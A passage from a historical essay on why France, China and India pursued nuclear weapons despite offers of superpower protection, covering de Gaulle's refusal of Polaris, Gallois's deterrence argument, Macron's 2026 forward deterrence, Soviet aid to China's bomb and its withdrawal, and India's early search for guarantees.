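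In April 1958 the French government set a deadline of 1960 for its first nuclear test. De Gaulle confirmed it after returning to power in June. The Mirage IV, the strategic bomber that would carry the weapon, also dates from before his return, so de Gaulle's pride can't be the whole explanation for the French bomb.

### The 1958 law and the proposal for a directorate

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, its partner in building the first bombs. In the summer of 1958 Congress amended it to allow sharing with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. Britain qualified because it had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, but France had not yet tested a bomb. Congress meant the condition to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also meant that France had to build a bomb first to get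 American help.

Pierre Messmer, de Gaulle's defence minister from 1960 to 1969, said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and de Gaulle had at first believed the amendment would give France access to some American information. He learned from later conversations with McNamara that it would not. He denied that the favour to Britain had annoyed them, since Britain and the United States had special ties of language and history.

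On 17 September 1958 de Gaulle called for a reform of NATO in a memorandum to Eisenhower (*Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower*, 1958), and he sent the same memorandum to Macmillan. According to *De Gaulle's NATO Policy in Perspective* (1967), he proposed that the United States, Britain and France decide jointly on world problems, including the use of nuclear weapons, and that the alliance expand to cover the whole world, with regional commands. Writers usually call this the directorate proposal, though de Gaulle did not use the word "directorate".

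De Gaulle tried again in May 1959, writing in *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower* that atomic weapons and the conditions of their use required France to take "certain precautions". In *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower*, Dillon listed three French demands: nuclear cooperation with a French say over nuclear use, a common policy for regions such as Africa, and regular consultation among the three powers. He told Eisenhower that the United States was unwilling or unable to meet them fully. It had offered three-way talks in Washington instead.

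De Gaulle was asking for something close to a veto over American weapons. That would have helped protect France from entrapment, which worried him a good deal. Messmer recalled that de Gaulle opposed an integrated NATO command in peacetime because he could not accept that others might drag France into a war against its will. But a veto could not have made an American president order a nuclear strike to save France, so the proposal did little to reduce the risk of abandonment.

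Messmer doubted that de Gaulle expected the Americans to agree. He called their refusal a reason for building the French force, then corrected himself: "In reality, a pretext". The timing supports him, because the French government had set its test date five months before the memorandum.

### What Kennedy offered at Nassau

By 1962 Britain had its own warheads but was running out of ways to deliver them. It had counted on Skybolt, an American missile that would have let its ageing bombers attack from a distance, and the United States was cancelling it. Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau, in the Bahamas, from 18 to 21 December. Kennedy offered to finish Skybolt if Britain paid half the remaining cost, or to supply another air-launched missile, Hound Dog. Macmillan declined both and asked for Polaris, which American submarines carried. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following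 Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* sets out what they agreed:

- The United States would supply Polaris missiles without warheads, "on a continuing basis".
- Britain would build the submarines and the warheads.
- Britain would assign the force to NATO and aim it according to NATO plans, and both governments would work towards a multilateral NATO force.
- Britain could use the force independently if its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

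Macmillan had to fight for the reserve clause. He said he would rather have no agreement than accept the American wording, which would look like an attempt "to keep the little boys quiet". He added that de Gaulle would say Britain had sold out. At the end of the meeting, Kennedy pointed out that American policy had always been to discredit national deterrents and that he could hardly start saying the opposite. Macmillan got his clause. According to UK Parliament, he later told the House of Commons that the British deterrent was interdependent for broad purposes, but that every sovereign state kept the right to its ultimate use.

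Kennedy had said at Nassau that de Gaulle should get the same offer if he wanted it. He wrote to de Gaulle, and on 29 December he invited the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, to lunch on his yacht. Alphand reported to Paris that Kennedy promised the crews would be entirely French (*Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville*, 1962). If France's paramount interests were threatened, the crews would follow only French orders and would not need foreign radio systems. Using Suez as his example, Kennedy said that if France acted alone somewhere and the Soviet Union threatened it with missiles, France could decide to use Polaris against Moscow or Kiev.

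So the United States was offering France a weapon for the kind of crisis in which it had failed to support France six years earlier. De Gaulle could not have hoped for much more control over firing the weapon.

France could not have armed the Polaris missiles it was offered. They would come without warheads, and TIME's *France* put the existing French warhead at 1,543 pounds, about twice what the missile could carry. France would also need help designing the submarines. Britain could handle both itself and had been entitled to American design information since 1958, so Polaris would have given it a working deterrent within a few years. American officials called the terms for France "similar" but said they could not make them "identical" without drastic changes in the law.

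Kennedy admitted as much to Alphand, saying that nobody could tell when French industry would produce a thermonuclear warhead small enough. Alphand came away feeling that the Americans might change their minds about helping, and de Gaulle could have tried to find out whether they would.

### Why de Gaulle said no

De Gaulle was polite in public for about two weeks, and in his first reply to Kennedy he called the offer "interesting and important". If an account in the weekly *Paris-Match*, relayed by TIME, is right, he had already refused in private. In that account, he told his ministers that France could not both take Polaris and pursue its national effort, so it would pursue the national effort. He also reportedly said that American and French interests were not always the same and would diverge more as Europe grew stronger.

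De Gaulle (1963) answered publicly in *Press conference held by General de Gaulle (14 January 1963)*, where he opposed British entry into the European Common Market and turned down Polaris. He said the missiles were no use to France, which had neither the submarines to launch them nor the warheads to fit them. Messmer thought the two refusals were connected. De Gaulle did not believe that Britain sincerely wanted to join Europe while it depended on the United States for its defence, and Nassau confirmed his view.

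Messmer said that de Gaulle "didn't hesitate for one instant" to refuse the American proposals, because they came with political and technical constraints and because the French force had to be technically as well as politically independent. He granted that the British could rightly call their force politically independent, but they could not build or maintain the missiles themselves.

If a British submarine captain had a British order to fire, an American president could not have stopped him that day. But missiles need spare parts, testing and eventually replacement. If the United States had stopped supplying these, the British force would have decayed over some years. Kennedy's terms therefore protected an ally if the United States objected in a crisis, but not if it slowly withdrew its help. Lanoszka notes that France, unlike Britain, can maintain its nuclear weapons without American technical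 support.

Britain also had more to lose than France by refusing. Without Polaris, Macmillan had no good successor to his bombers. De Gaulle had the Mirage IV bomber nearly ready, with French missiles planned to follow it. Kennedy told Alphand that France could take Polaris and still build a separate national force, but he conceded that doing both would cost too much. For France, accepting Polaris would probably have meant giving up its own missile industry.

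The Americans tried once more in the summer of 1963, after agreeing on a partial nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union and Britain. Kennedy told reporters that he recognised France as a nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Act, according to an August 1963 dispatch in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. In return for help, France would have to accept some form of multilateral deterrent, according to TIME's *Cold War*. *Memorandum from Under Secretary of State George W. Ball to President Kennedy* (Ball, 1963) advised against the idea, arguing that de Gaulle would take help only without political conditions and that unconditional help would damage American interests in Europe.

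### Gallois's case for a small force

The best-known argument for the French force came from Pierre Gallois, a retired air force general. Doubts about the American promise had spread since Sputnik, and Gallois shared them, concluding that no nuclear power could protect another country. In 1964, de Gaulle similarly called American protection "an uncertain protectorate".

Gallois also argued that France could deter an attack with a smaller force than the United States needed, because an attacker compares what it would lose with what it would gain, and it would gain less by defeating France. As the article in Air & Space Forces Magazine explains his reasoning, the Soviet Union might conceivably sacrifice 20 million people and a third of its industry to annihilate the United States, but it would hardly accept such losses to annihilate France. The French would aim at cities, which are large and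 easy to hit, so they could manage with few and fairly crude weapons.

In the terms used earlier, deterrence works if *p* × *D* > *G*. Gallois claimed that *G* is modest for France, that *p* is close to 1 because France would be defending itself, and that *D* therefore need only be a little larger than *G*.

McNamara attacked this view at a meeting of NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962 and in a public speech at the University of Michigan the next month. He called weak national nuclear forces dangerous, expensive and not credible. He argued that a small force could not destroy enough Soviet weapons to matter, and that firing it at Soviet cities would be suicide because the Soviet Union would destroy the country in return. Independent forces might also undermine his plan for keeping a nuclear war limited. Messmer says he was the only minister to answer in the open session. He replied that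 the French force would not stay weak, but did not dispute that weak forces have drawbacks.

Part of McNamara's criticism concerns whether the force would survive. Let *s* be the share of it that survives a first strike and gets through the enemy's defences. The condition becomes:

*p* × *s* × *D* > *G*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that France is worth 60 units to the Soviet Union, that the whole French force could do 100 units of damage, and that Soviet leaders are 90 percent sure France would fire. If the whole force survives and gets through, the expected damage is 90, which is more than France is worth to them. If only half does, the expected damage is 45, and they gain by attacking. To deter the attack, France needs about two-thirds of its force to get through.

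The first French force would have struggled to reach that. The plan was for 50 Mirage IVs, each carrying one bomb of about 60 kilotons, three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Twelve would be in the air at any time, 12 on four-minute alert and 12 on 45-minute alert, with the other 14 in overhaul. A surprise attack that destroyed every aircraft on the ground would have left 12, which would still have had to get past Soviet air defences. Twelve bombs on Soviet cities would still have been a catastrophe, so whether they were enough to deter an attack depended on how badly the Soviet leaders wanted France. McNamara's point about survival became much weaker after January 1972, when the first French missile submarine went on patrol.

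The point about suicide is harder to answer, and more submarines do not help. A French president would have little reason to hold back if Soviet missiles were already destroying France, but if Soviet tanks were crossing the Rhine and French cities were still intact, he would have to choose between occupation and annihilation. When France faced defeat in 1940, it asked for an armistice. The French threat was more believable than the American one because France itself was at stake, but Gallois was wrong to treat French retaliation as nearly automatic. Messmer said the early force was too weak for any gradual response and that for France "it was really all or nothing". The lack of a gradual response made the choice worse for a president, though it also gave an attacker good reason not to test him.

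Gallois's argument also justifies too much, because if no country can protect another, every country that can build a bomb should do so. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, called it normal and inevitable that all major countries would come to possess atomic weapons. But de Gaulle had ended the nuclear talks with West Germany and Italy partly because, as Messmer recalled, the Soviet Union regarded a German bomb as a reason for war. Gallois suggested that Hungary could have avoided the Soviet invasion of 1956 if it had been able to inflict "three 'Hiroshimas'" on the Soviet Union, but he didn't explain how Hungary could have built the bombs with Soviet troops already on its soil.

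### What it cost

De Gaulle's government sent parliament its plan for the nuclear force in the autumn of 1960. TIME gave the cost as $1.3 billion over five years, or about 6.4 billion new francs, for 50 bombers, a handful of missiles and one nuclear-powered submarine. That is $260 million a year, around 7 percent of the roughly $3.9 billion France then spent each year on defence.

Nuclear forces' share of spending grew a great deal, and at its peak in the later 1960s they took roughly a quarter of the defence budget and half of the equipment budget. American policy directly caused some of this spending. The United States would not sell France enriched uranium for a hydrogen bomb, so France had to build its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte.

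Members of the parliamentary finance and defence committees objected that such a small force would cost a lot without bringing parity with the Americans or the Soviets. Other critics pointed out that West Germany could probably get Polaris missiles with American warheads through NATO for free, and use the savings to compete with French industry. These French politicians were making Olson and Zeckhauser's free-riding argument six years before the two economists published it.

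### Security or rank?

Messmer's testimony suggests that rank mattered more to de Gaulle than security. Asked why the force was so essential to de Gaulle, Messmer began with the general's grand idea of France. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, so France should have them too, and Messmer believed this was the "main idea". He mentioned the need to hit back at any country that could hit France only after that. He also confirmed a story told by Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander. Around 1960 de Gaulle got Norstad to agree that there was no immediate Soviet threat to Western Europe, then said he therefore had to put French morale before Europe's security.

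But de Gaulle knew that a nuclear force took at least ten years to build, so a government that waited for an immediate threat would start too late. Messmer said that de Gaulle had a tragic view of history and wanted France to have every possible resource for whatever came. That is a long-term security motive. When the interviewer asked him at the end to choose between security and prestige, Messmer said that both answers were true.

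His account has limits because he was a loyal Gaullist speaking two decades later, and he became defence minister only days before the first test. He is a good source on what de Gaulle thought, but a poor one on the decisions of 1954–58, which other men made soon after the United States had disappointed them.

Macmillan was just as frank about status at Nassau. He told Kennedy that "the whole thing is ridiculous", since a few British units added nothing to a stock of weapons that could already blow up the world. He said Britain wanted them partly to keep up with other countries, and because it did not want to be "a clown, or a satellite". If Britain and France both wanted status, that wish can't explain why only Britain took Polaris.

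Macmillan and de Gaulle disagreed about what would give their countries international standing. Macmillan thought that a British force inside an American partnership would make other governments, especially the American one, take British advice seriously. De Gaulle thought that a force that depended on the Americans would lose much of its value. Each country's industrial capabilities also favoured its leader's choice, because Britain could use the missiles, while France had no suitable warhead for them. De Gaulle might well have refused even with a suitable warhead, but nobody can be sure, because he never faced that choice.

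### How independent was it?

France kept American protection while it built its own nuclear force. Messmer agreed that the American troops in West Germany made France significantly safer, and he believed de Gaulle thought so too. He said the smaller allies and West Germany had accepted McNamara's strategy of flexible response because they had no choice. West Germany needed American soldiers on its territory and had to go along with American strategy to keep them, but the French, he said, "were not obliged to do so."

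Messmer attributed this to French policy, but geography was much of the reason. The Americans could not defend West Germany without also defending France behind it, so a threat to abandon France would have meant little unless they abandoned West Germany as well. The American troops defending West Germany also protected France while its nuclear force was too small to survive an attack. West Germany could not have counted on that protection if it had built a bomb.

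The force also relied on American-built aircraft. The Mirage IV bomber had an operating radius of only about 1,000 miles without refuelling, so France bought 12 KC-135F tankers from the United States. The bombers needed these tankers to reach many of their targets.

The United States later helped with the weapons too. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in *Foreign Policy* that American officials had been doing so secretly since Richard Nixon's presidency. American law still limited what they could hand over, so they used what they called negative guidance. French scientists described their plans, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. This saved France time and money on missiles and on making warheads smaller, the problem that had made Polaris useless to it in 1963.

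Messmer told WGBH that France had become "completely independent" by building its force alone, although he was prime minister from 1972 to 1974, when some of this help was under way. Still, France had working weapons before the help began and could have kept them if the help had stopped. Nixon was also willing to give a country that already had nuclear weapons much of what Kennedy would give only in exchange for a multilateral force.

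### France as protector

On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany, Emmanuel Macron offered other Europeans a part in what he called forward deterrence. *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) traces the idea that an attack on a neighbour might affect France's vital interests to a French White Paper of 1972. The practical measures were new, and OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) lists joint exercises, visiting aircraft and overflights among them.

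In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, Macron (2026) also ruled out sharing the final decision, its planning or its execution. France alone would define its vital interests. For that reason, he said, France would give no guarantee in the strict sense. He added that a rigid guarantee would be unwise because it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce an adversary's uncertainty. American officials have defended the ambiguity of their own promise in much the same way, and French leaders of the 1960s found it unconvincing.

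Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) calls the offer updated Gaullism and notes that it is also meant to prevent proliferation. The offer also helps France with its old problem of protecting its nuclear weapons from attack. Macron compared aircraft scattered across the continent to submarines hidden in the ocean, since both are harder for an enemy to find and destroy. He also wants partners to contribute conventional forces, including early warning, air defence and long-range strike. He ordered an increase in the number of French warheads, which was about 290 before the speech, and said France would stop publishing the total.

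French officials think their promise could be more credible than the American one because their neighbours' security matters far more to France than to the United States. Meduza reported this in *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026), drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*. Their argument is plausible for Belgium or Germany. But Gallois held that no nuclear power would accept destruction for another country, and he made no exception for France. A French president asked to defend Helsinki would have to risk Paris, and de Gaulle did not trust an American president to take that kind of risk for France.

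Macron named eight partners in March: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. CNA's *歐洲防衛自主 挪威簽協議加入法國核嚇阻倡議* (2026) reported in June that Norway had joined through an agreement in which the two countries promised each other military help if necessary. Euractiv's *La Finlande rejoint l'initiative française de dissuasion nucléaire « avancée »* reported that Finland became the tenth partner in September. The number was still ten on 3 December, according to Euronews' *Dissuasion avancée* (2026). Norway and Finland have both said they will not host nuclear weapons in peacetime.

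These governments are keeping the American umbrella and adding French protection to it. They are getting much less than Kennedy offered de Gaulle, since France is giving them no missiles, no crews of their own and no right to act alone in an emergency. The NPT would forbid all of them except Britain from having their own nuclear force anyway. A minister from one of the ten told the *Journal* that France would let them take part in its deterrence as much as the Americans do. France is offering less in one respect, because some allies have a second key to the American bombs in Europe and none will have one to the French weapons. Italy, which hosts some of those American bombs, declined Macron's offer. The three Baltic states, which are the most exposed to Russia, are not taking part.

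## China: building a bomb after Soviet help was withdrawn

De Gaulle refused American missiles partly because the United States could later stop supplying parts. China took that risk with the Soviet Union, accepting reactors, missiles, engineers and a promise of a sample atomic bomb. The Soviet Union withdrew its help when the work was about half done, and China tested its own bomb in October 1964.

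### The guarantee of 1950

Mao Zedong's communists took power in October 1949, and that December Mao went to Moscow to seek an alliance. The Wilson Center's *The Sino-Soviet Alliance, 70 Years Later* recounts that Stalin at first told him he did not want one, but Stalin soon changed his mind. The two countries signed a 30-year treaty on 14 February 1950. If Japan or a state allied with Japan attacked either country, the other would immediately help "with all the means at its disposal", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs summary. The two countries had in mind the United States, which was then occupying Japan.

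*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), the fullest study of the Chinese and Russian archives on this subject, argues that Soviet diplomats chose the phrase to hint at nuclear protection. Stalin also showed Mao a film of the first Soviet atomic test to demonstrate how well the Soviet Union could protect its allies, but Mao came home more determined that China should have its own nuclear weapons.

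### American threats and the decision of January 1955

The treaty did not stop the United States from threatening China with nuclear weapons. In November 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, President Truman said that using the bomb was under active consideration. In 1953 Eisenhower's officials hinted through intermediaries that they might use it if the armistice talks failed, though historians disagree about whether the hints reached Mao. On 3 September 1954, Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island just off the mainland that Chiang Kai-shek's Taiwan-based Nationalists held. The United States, which backed the Nationalists, again threatened nuclear attack.

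Khrushchev visited Beijing that October, and Mao asked him for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev was surprised. He said the Soviet Union already protected China and advised Mao to spend the money on the economy. He offered only a small research reactor. On 15 January 1955 Mao and other party leaders approved a weapons programme anyway. Mao told them that China would succeed now that it had Soviet help, and could also succeed by itself.

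The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* treats the American threats over Taiwan as critical to Mao's decision to build a bomb, but the dates only partly support this. Mao told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in October 1954 that China had just started research on a bomb, and he made his decision in January 1955. The bluntest public threat of the crisis came that March, when Eisenhower compared using nuclear weapons to using a bullet.

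American threats since 1950 probably explain why Mao wanted a bomb, but more immediate events explain why he started at the January meeting. Geologists had recently found uranium in southern China, and two days after the meeting the Soviet government announced an offer of civilian nuclear aid. In April 1956 Mao gave his own reason for wanting a bomb: "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing." In the same speech he asked to cut military spending from 30 percent of the state budget to about 20 percent, because he thought only a faster-growing economy could pay for a bomb.

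### What the Soviet Union promised and what it delivered

For two years the Soviet Union helped only with civilian work. The Chinese repeatedly told Soviet officials that they wanted material for a bomb, but the officials did not respond.

Soviet politics made Moscow more willing to help. In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and he immediately sent an envoy to ask for Mao's support, which Mao gave. The Soviets had made no decision in June on a Chinese request for help with bombs and missiles, but when China repeated the request in July, they agreed within weeks. Shen and Xia conclude that Khrushchev was repaying a political debt, and the timing strongly supports this.

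In the agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised:

- a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints;
- equipment for enriching uranium, and the uranium gas to start the plant;
- sample missiles and help with making more;
- help with designing a test site and training people to carry out a test.

Khrushchev's offer went further than the one Kennedy made to de Gaulle five years later. Kennedy would have supplied missiles without warheads, whereas Khrushchev was offering the means to make both. A Soviet negotiator told the Chinese that his country had never offered anyone such an agreement.

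A good deal of the Soviet help arrived before it was withdrawn. Soviet engineers finished a research reactor and a cyclotron near Beijing in 1958. Two trains brought short-range R-2 missiles, and 103 Soviet specialists came to teach the Chinese to use them. A former Chinese vice minister put the number of Soviet specialists in the nuclear programme at more than 1,000, while Russian sources give 640. The nuclear specialists chose sites, designed plants and trained Chinese staff to run them.

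But the Soviet Union kept China behind by withholding its newer technology. The R-2 was an improved version of the German V-2 of the Second World War, and the Soviet army had already retired it. Soviet bomb designers could lecture only on a 1951 design, and each could discuss only the part he had worked on. The commander of the Soviet rocket forces told one missile expert to discuss only equipment China already had. The Soviet Union also declined to share nuclear submarine technology and did not transfer the advanced barrier technology that a uranium enrichment plant needs. Khrushchev later falsely claimed that he had kept no secrets from the Chinese.

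### The joint fleet and the shelling of Jinmen

In April 1958 the Soviet defence minister proposed building a long-wave radio station on the Chinese coast to communicate with Soviet submarines in the Pacific. The Soviet Union offered to pay most of the cost, but China insisted on paying all of it and owning the station.

In July, after Premier Zhou Enlai had asked for help with nuclear submarines, the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, made a second proposal, for a joint fleet. According to Sinica's *This Week in China's History*, his instructions also covered sharing submarine bases and discouraging a Chinese move against Taiwan.

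Mao was furious. He told Yudin on 22 July that he had been unable to eat or sleep after their talk the day before (*Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin*, Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1958). He saw both proposals as attempts to control Chinese territory and forces. His suspicion was natural, whatever Khrushchev intended, because Soviet troops had left their last naval base in China only three years earlier. Khrushchev flew to Beijing within days. "How could you think that we would treat you in such a way", he asked Mao, according to a transcript in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1958). Khrushchev then dropped the idea.

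The joint fleet resembled the Multilateral Force that American officials later promoted in Europe. In both cases a patron answered an ally's request for nuclear technology by proposing to share control. West Germany supported the American proposal because it had little hope of getting its own weapons. Mao already had a written promise of a bomb, so he had much less reason to settle for a share in a fleet.

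On 23 August, three weeks after Khrushchev left, Chinese guns opened fire on Jinmen again. Mao had not consulted him, but the Soviet Union still issued two public statements in September offering China nuclear protection. The first came on 7 September, a day after Zhou had proposed new talks with the United States, when war was already becoming less likely. Chinese leaders could reasonably wonder whether they could have relied on Soviet protection a week earlier.

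Khrushchev feared entrapment, as patrons usually do. The Soviet Union would share the blame for an attack it had learned about only when the shelling began, and it might be drawn into a resulting war. The two governments also quarrelled over an American Sidewinder missile that had landed in China without exploding. Soviet engineers wanted to study it, but the Chinese delayed for months and then handed it over without its guidance sensor.

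### The letter of June 1959

The Soviet Union had meanwhile packed the model bomb and its documents into sealed railway cars. Soviet officials first asked the Chinese to build a secure storeroom for it, then said the storeroom was not secure enough. The cars sat under guard for about half a year with no order to send them.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership approved a letter to the Chinese party explaining that it would not send the model for now. The Soviet Union was negotiating a ban on nuclear tests with the United States and Britain, and Western governments might break off the talks if they learned it had sent the model. The Soviet leaders wrote that China would need at least two years to produce material for a bomb anyway, and the two parties could decide then what to do. They also repeated their guarantee that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp if war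 came.

The test ban was probably not the main reason the Soviet Union withdrew its help. Khrushchev had already stopped Soviet tests and was seeking a ban in April 1958, when he assured Zhou that the model bomb would come quickly. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, emphasises Khrushchev's alarm at Mao's views on nuclear war. In November 1957 Mao had told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that if half of mankind died, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. Khrushchev still gave Zhou his assurance five months after that speech. By 1959, however, Mao had started a crisis with the United States without telling Khrushchev, who was now secure at home and needed Mao's support less.

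Shen and Xia think he meant the letter as a warning rather than a complete break, and other military help did continue for a while. If so, the warning failed, because Zhou told the ministry in charge of the bomb that China would now start from the beginning by itself, and allowed eight years for the work. The programme later took the name Project 596, after the year and month of the letter. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, called the Soviet decision a blunder because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and gave up the Soviet Union's leverage over it.

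Relations worsened after Mao and Khrushchev argued in Beijing that October. In the summer of 1960 Khrushchev recalled the specialists, and those in the nuclear industry had all left by 23 August, taking important blueprints with them. Of the 30 nuclear plants and other projects the Soviet Union had agreed to help build, China had completed nine. Another nine had to shut down because equipment and materials had not arrived. Mao told a party conference in July that if Khrushchev had supplied the technology, it would have been "a difficult debt to repay".

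### A bomb during a famine

The Soviet Union withdrew its help during a famine caused by the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise and collectivise China rapidly. Zhao puts the deaths at 30 million or more. Many officials wanted to stop the nuclear programme, but Mao kept it going, and in July 1961 the party's Central Committee gave it many extra resources, including experienced managers and scientists from other ministries, two technical schools, a mining team, a Beijing hospital and military priority for its rail shipments. According to the CIA's *Cost of the Program*, a report from about 1965, China's leaders protected weapons work from the worst of the crisis.

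Nobody outside China knew what this cost. In *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, James Barnett (1966), an American army engineer, listed the facilities such a programme needs, priced them at what similar American ones had cost, and arrived at $2.5 billion for 1957 to 1964. The other estimates he collected run from about $250 million to a possible $6.8 billion, and GPS Daily gives $4.1 billion without explaining how it was calculated. American prices are a doubtful guide to costs in China, where labour was cheap and precision equipment was scarce, so Barnett's figure indicates only the rough scale.

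On the figures he uses for the Chinese economy, $2.5 billion is about 0.7 percent of eight years' output. That share understates what China gave up. The CIA analysts thought the use of skilled people mattered more than the money, because China had only a few thousand highly trained scientists and engineers and had assigned a very large share of the best to weapons. The chemical industry was left short of them, which limited the supply of fertiliser. Barnett calculated that the money spent on the bomb would have bought 38 fertiliser plants, enough to meet the lowest estimate of China's needs. But new plants would have taken years to build, and the famine had more to do with Mao's farm policies than with a lack of factories. Zhou told foreign visitors in November 1964 that the programme had been an enormous burden.

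### Why the United States did not attack

China was now in the dangerous position that Walt Rostow later described to the West Germans. Its enemies knew that it was building a bomb, it could not yet retaliate, and its patron had become hostile.

Documents summarised by the National Security Archive (2001), a Washington research group that collects declassified records, show that Kennedy and his advisers considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear plants, either by bombing them or by sending in covert raiders. They also discussed military action with officials from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, and historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

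State Department planners then argued that there was little need for a strike. In an October 1963 study, they accepted that a few bombs would help China deter an attack on its own territory. But they thought the United States could still do far more damage to China than China could do in return, so it could keep defending its Asian allies much as before. They expected China to limit itself to border clashes and support for revolutionaries. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably.

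The Americans also could not be sure of hitting the right targets. They had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Sixteen months after the test, Barnett still doubted that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou could have produced enough of it, and he guessed that the Chinese had used small machines scattered among universities and laboratories. An attack based on such poor intelligence might have started a war with China and delayed the bomb by only a few years.

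On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. They would consider hitting its nuclear plants if the United States and China were already fighting. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, spoke to the Soviet ambassador about possible joint action, but the ambassador gave him no encouragement.

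The 1950 treaty probably did little to protect China here. The Americans had twice approached the Soviet Union about acting together against the Chinese programme, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected the Soviets to fight for China. Distance, secrecy and the American memory of fighting the Chinese army in Korea probably protected China more. West Germany had none of these advantages, with Soviet troops just across its border and foreign powers holding rights over Berlin.

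### The test and the two explanations for it

In September 1964 Zhou asked Mao whether to test that autumn, test the next spring or wait for strategic reasons. Mao chose the autumn. On 16 October, two days after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power, China exploded a 22-kiloton bomb on a tower at Lop Nur in the western desert. It promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The test alarmed India and Japan, and both looked to the existing nuclear powers for reassurance.

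The dates suggest that China would have built a bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. Mao approved the programme in January 1955, when relations were good and more than four years before the Soviet letter of 1959. He had a Soviet nuclear guarantee throughout. Khrushchev described it to him in person in 1954, stated it publicly in 1958 and repeated it in 1959, but Shen and Xia conclude that Mao was not interested. There is little sign that a firmer promise would have changed his mind, though it might have calmed Adenauer.

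Soviet conduct did change how China built the bomb. Until 1959 the Chinese planned around Soviet designs and equipment and kept asking for the promised model bomb. Building one without Soviet help was their fallback. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the missile programme, had said in October 1956 that they would go ahead "with or without the Soviet aid". If Khrushchev had kept his word, China would probably have had a bomb sooner and depended for years on Soviet parts and advice. He might then have had some influence over how China used it, as the United States had over the British force.

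Scholars differ on how much the Soviet help mattered. *China Builds the Bomb* (Lewis and Xue 1988), the standard history in English, found that the help was critical at the start but that the Chinese did most of the work without it, according to a review in Publishers Weekly. Shen and Xia go further, saying that China could not have tested in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues instead that foreign help held China back in the long run, citing equipment that never came or that the Soviets had described only vaguely. Those failures were real, but they are better evidence that the broken promise hurt China than that China would have been better off without a reactor, trained staff and a half-built enrichment plant.

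Zhou's eight-year plan would have produced a bomb by 1967, but China tested one after a little over five years. Khrushchev had recalled his engineers and kept the model bomb, but thousands of Chinese had already learned from the engineers. In South Korea, the United States stopped Park's programme before the French had delivered the reprocessing plant, and it could still offer him reactors and continued protection. Khrushchev acted after China had the foundations of a nuclear industry, and by recalling everyone in 1960 he left himself nothing more to withhold. The cutoff was still expensive for China, because its engineers had not yet mastered the Soviet designs and had to restart many projects from the beginning when the country could not feed itself.

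China's leaders soon came to fear the Soviet Union, their former patron, more than any other country. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, Mao worried about a Soviet nuclear strike and ordered the army to prepare for one. The 1950 treaty, which promised help by all available means, was still formally in force.

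## India: seeking a guarantee before choosing the bomb

China defeated India in a war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, which left India with a nuclear-armed enemy on its border. India had no treaty ally because Jawaharlal Nehru, its first prime minister, had kept it out of both Cold War blocs, a policy called non-alignment. For four years after the test, Indian governments sought protection from the United States and the Soviet Union without joining either side, but they never got a promise they thought worth having. India refused to sign the NPT, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state in 1998.

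Non-alignment protected India from entrapment in a bloc's wars, but it also ruled out foreign bases. Without a patron's troops or warheads on its territory, India could get little more than promises.

### Nehru's letters of November 1962

Chinese forces attacked across the disputed Himalayan border on 20 October 1962, while Kennedy was occupied with Soviet missiles in Cuba. The United States and Britain began flying in weapons. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the formal agreement of 14 November, India had only to use the weapons against "outright Chinese aggression", let American representatives observe their use and return any surplus. It did not have to join an alliance.

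Five days later, as the Indian front in the north-east was collapsing, Nehru wrote to Kennedy twice in one day. In the second letter (reproduced in full on the website History in Pieces), he asked for at least 12 squadrons of supersonic fighters and for radar, all operated by Americans until Indians were trained. The Americans would defend Indian cities and, if possible, fight Chinese aircraft over India, while Indian pilots attacked Chinese troops and supply lines. He also asked for two squadrons of B-47 bombers. *John F. Kennedy's Forgotten Crisis* (Riedel, 2015) puts the whole request at 350 combat aircraft. A few days earlier, the American ambassador, John Kenneth Galbraith, had told Kennedy that nothing mattered more to Nehru than keeping up "the semblance of this independence".

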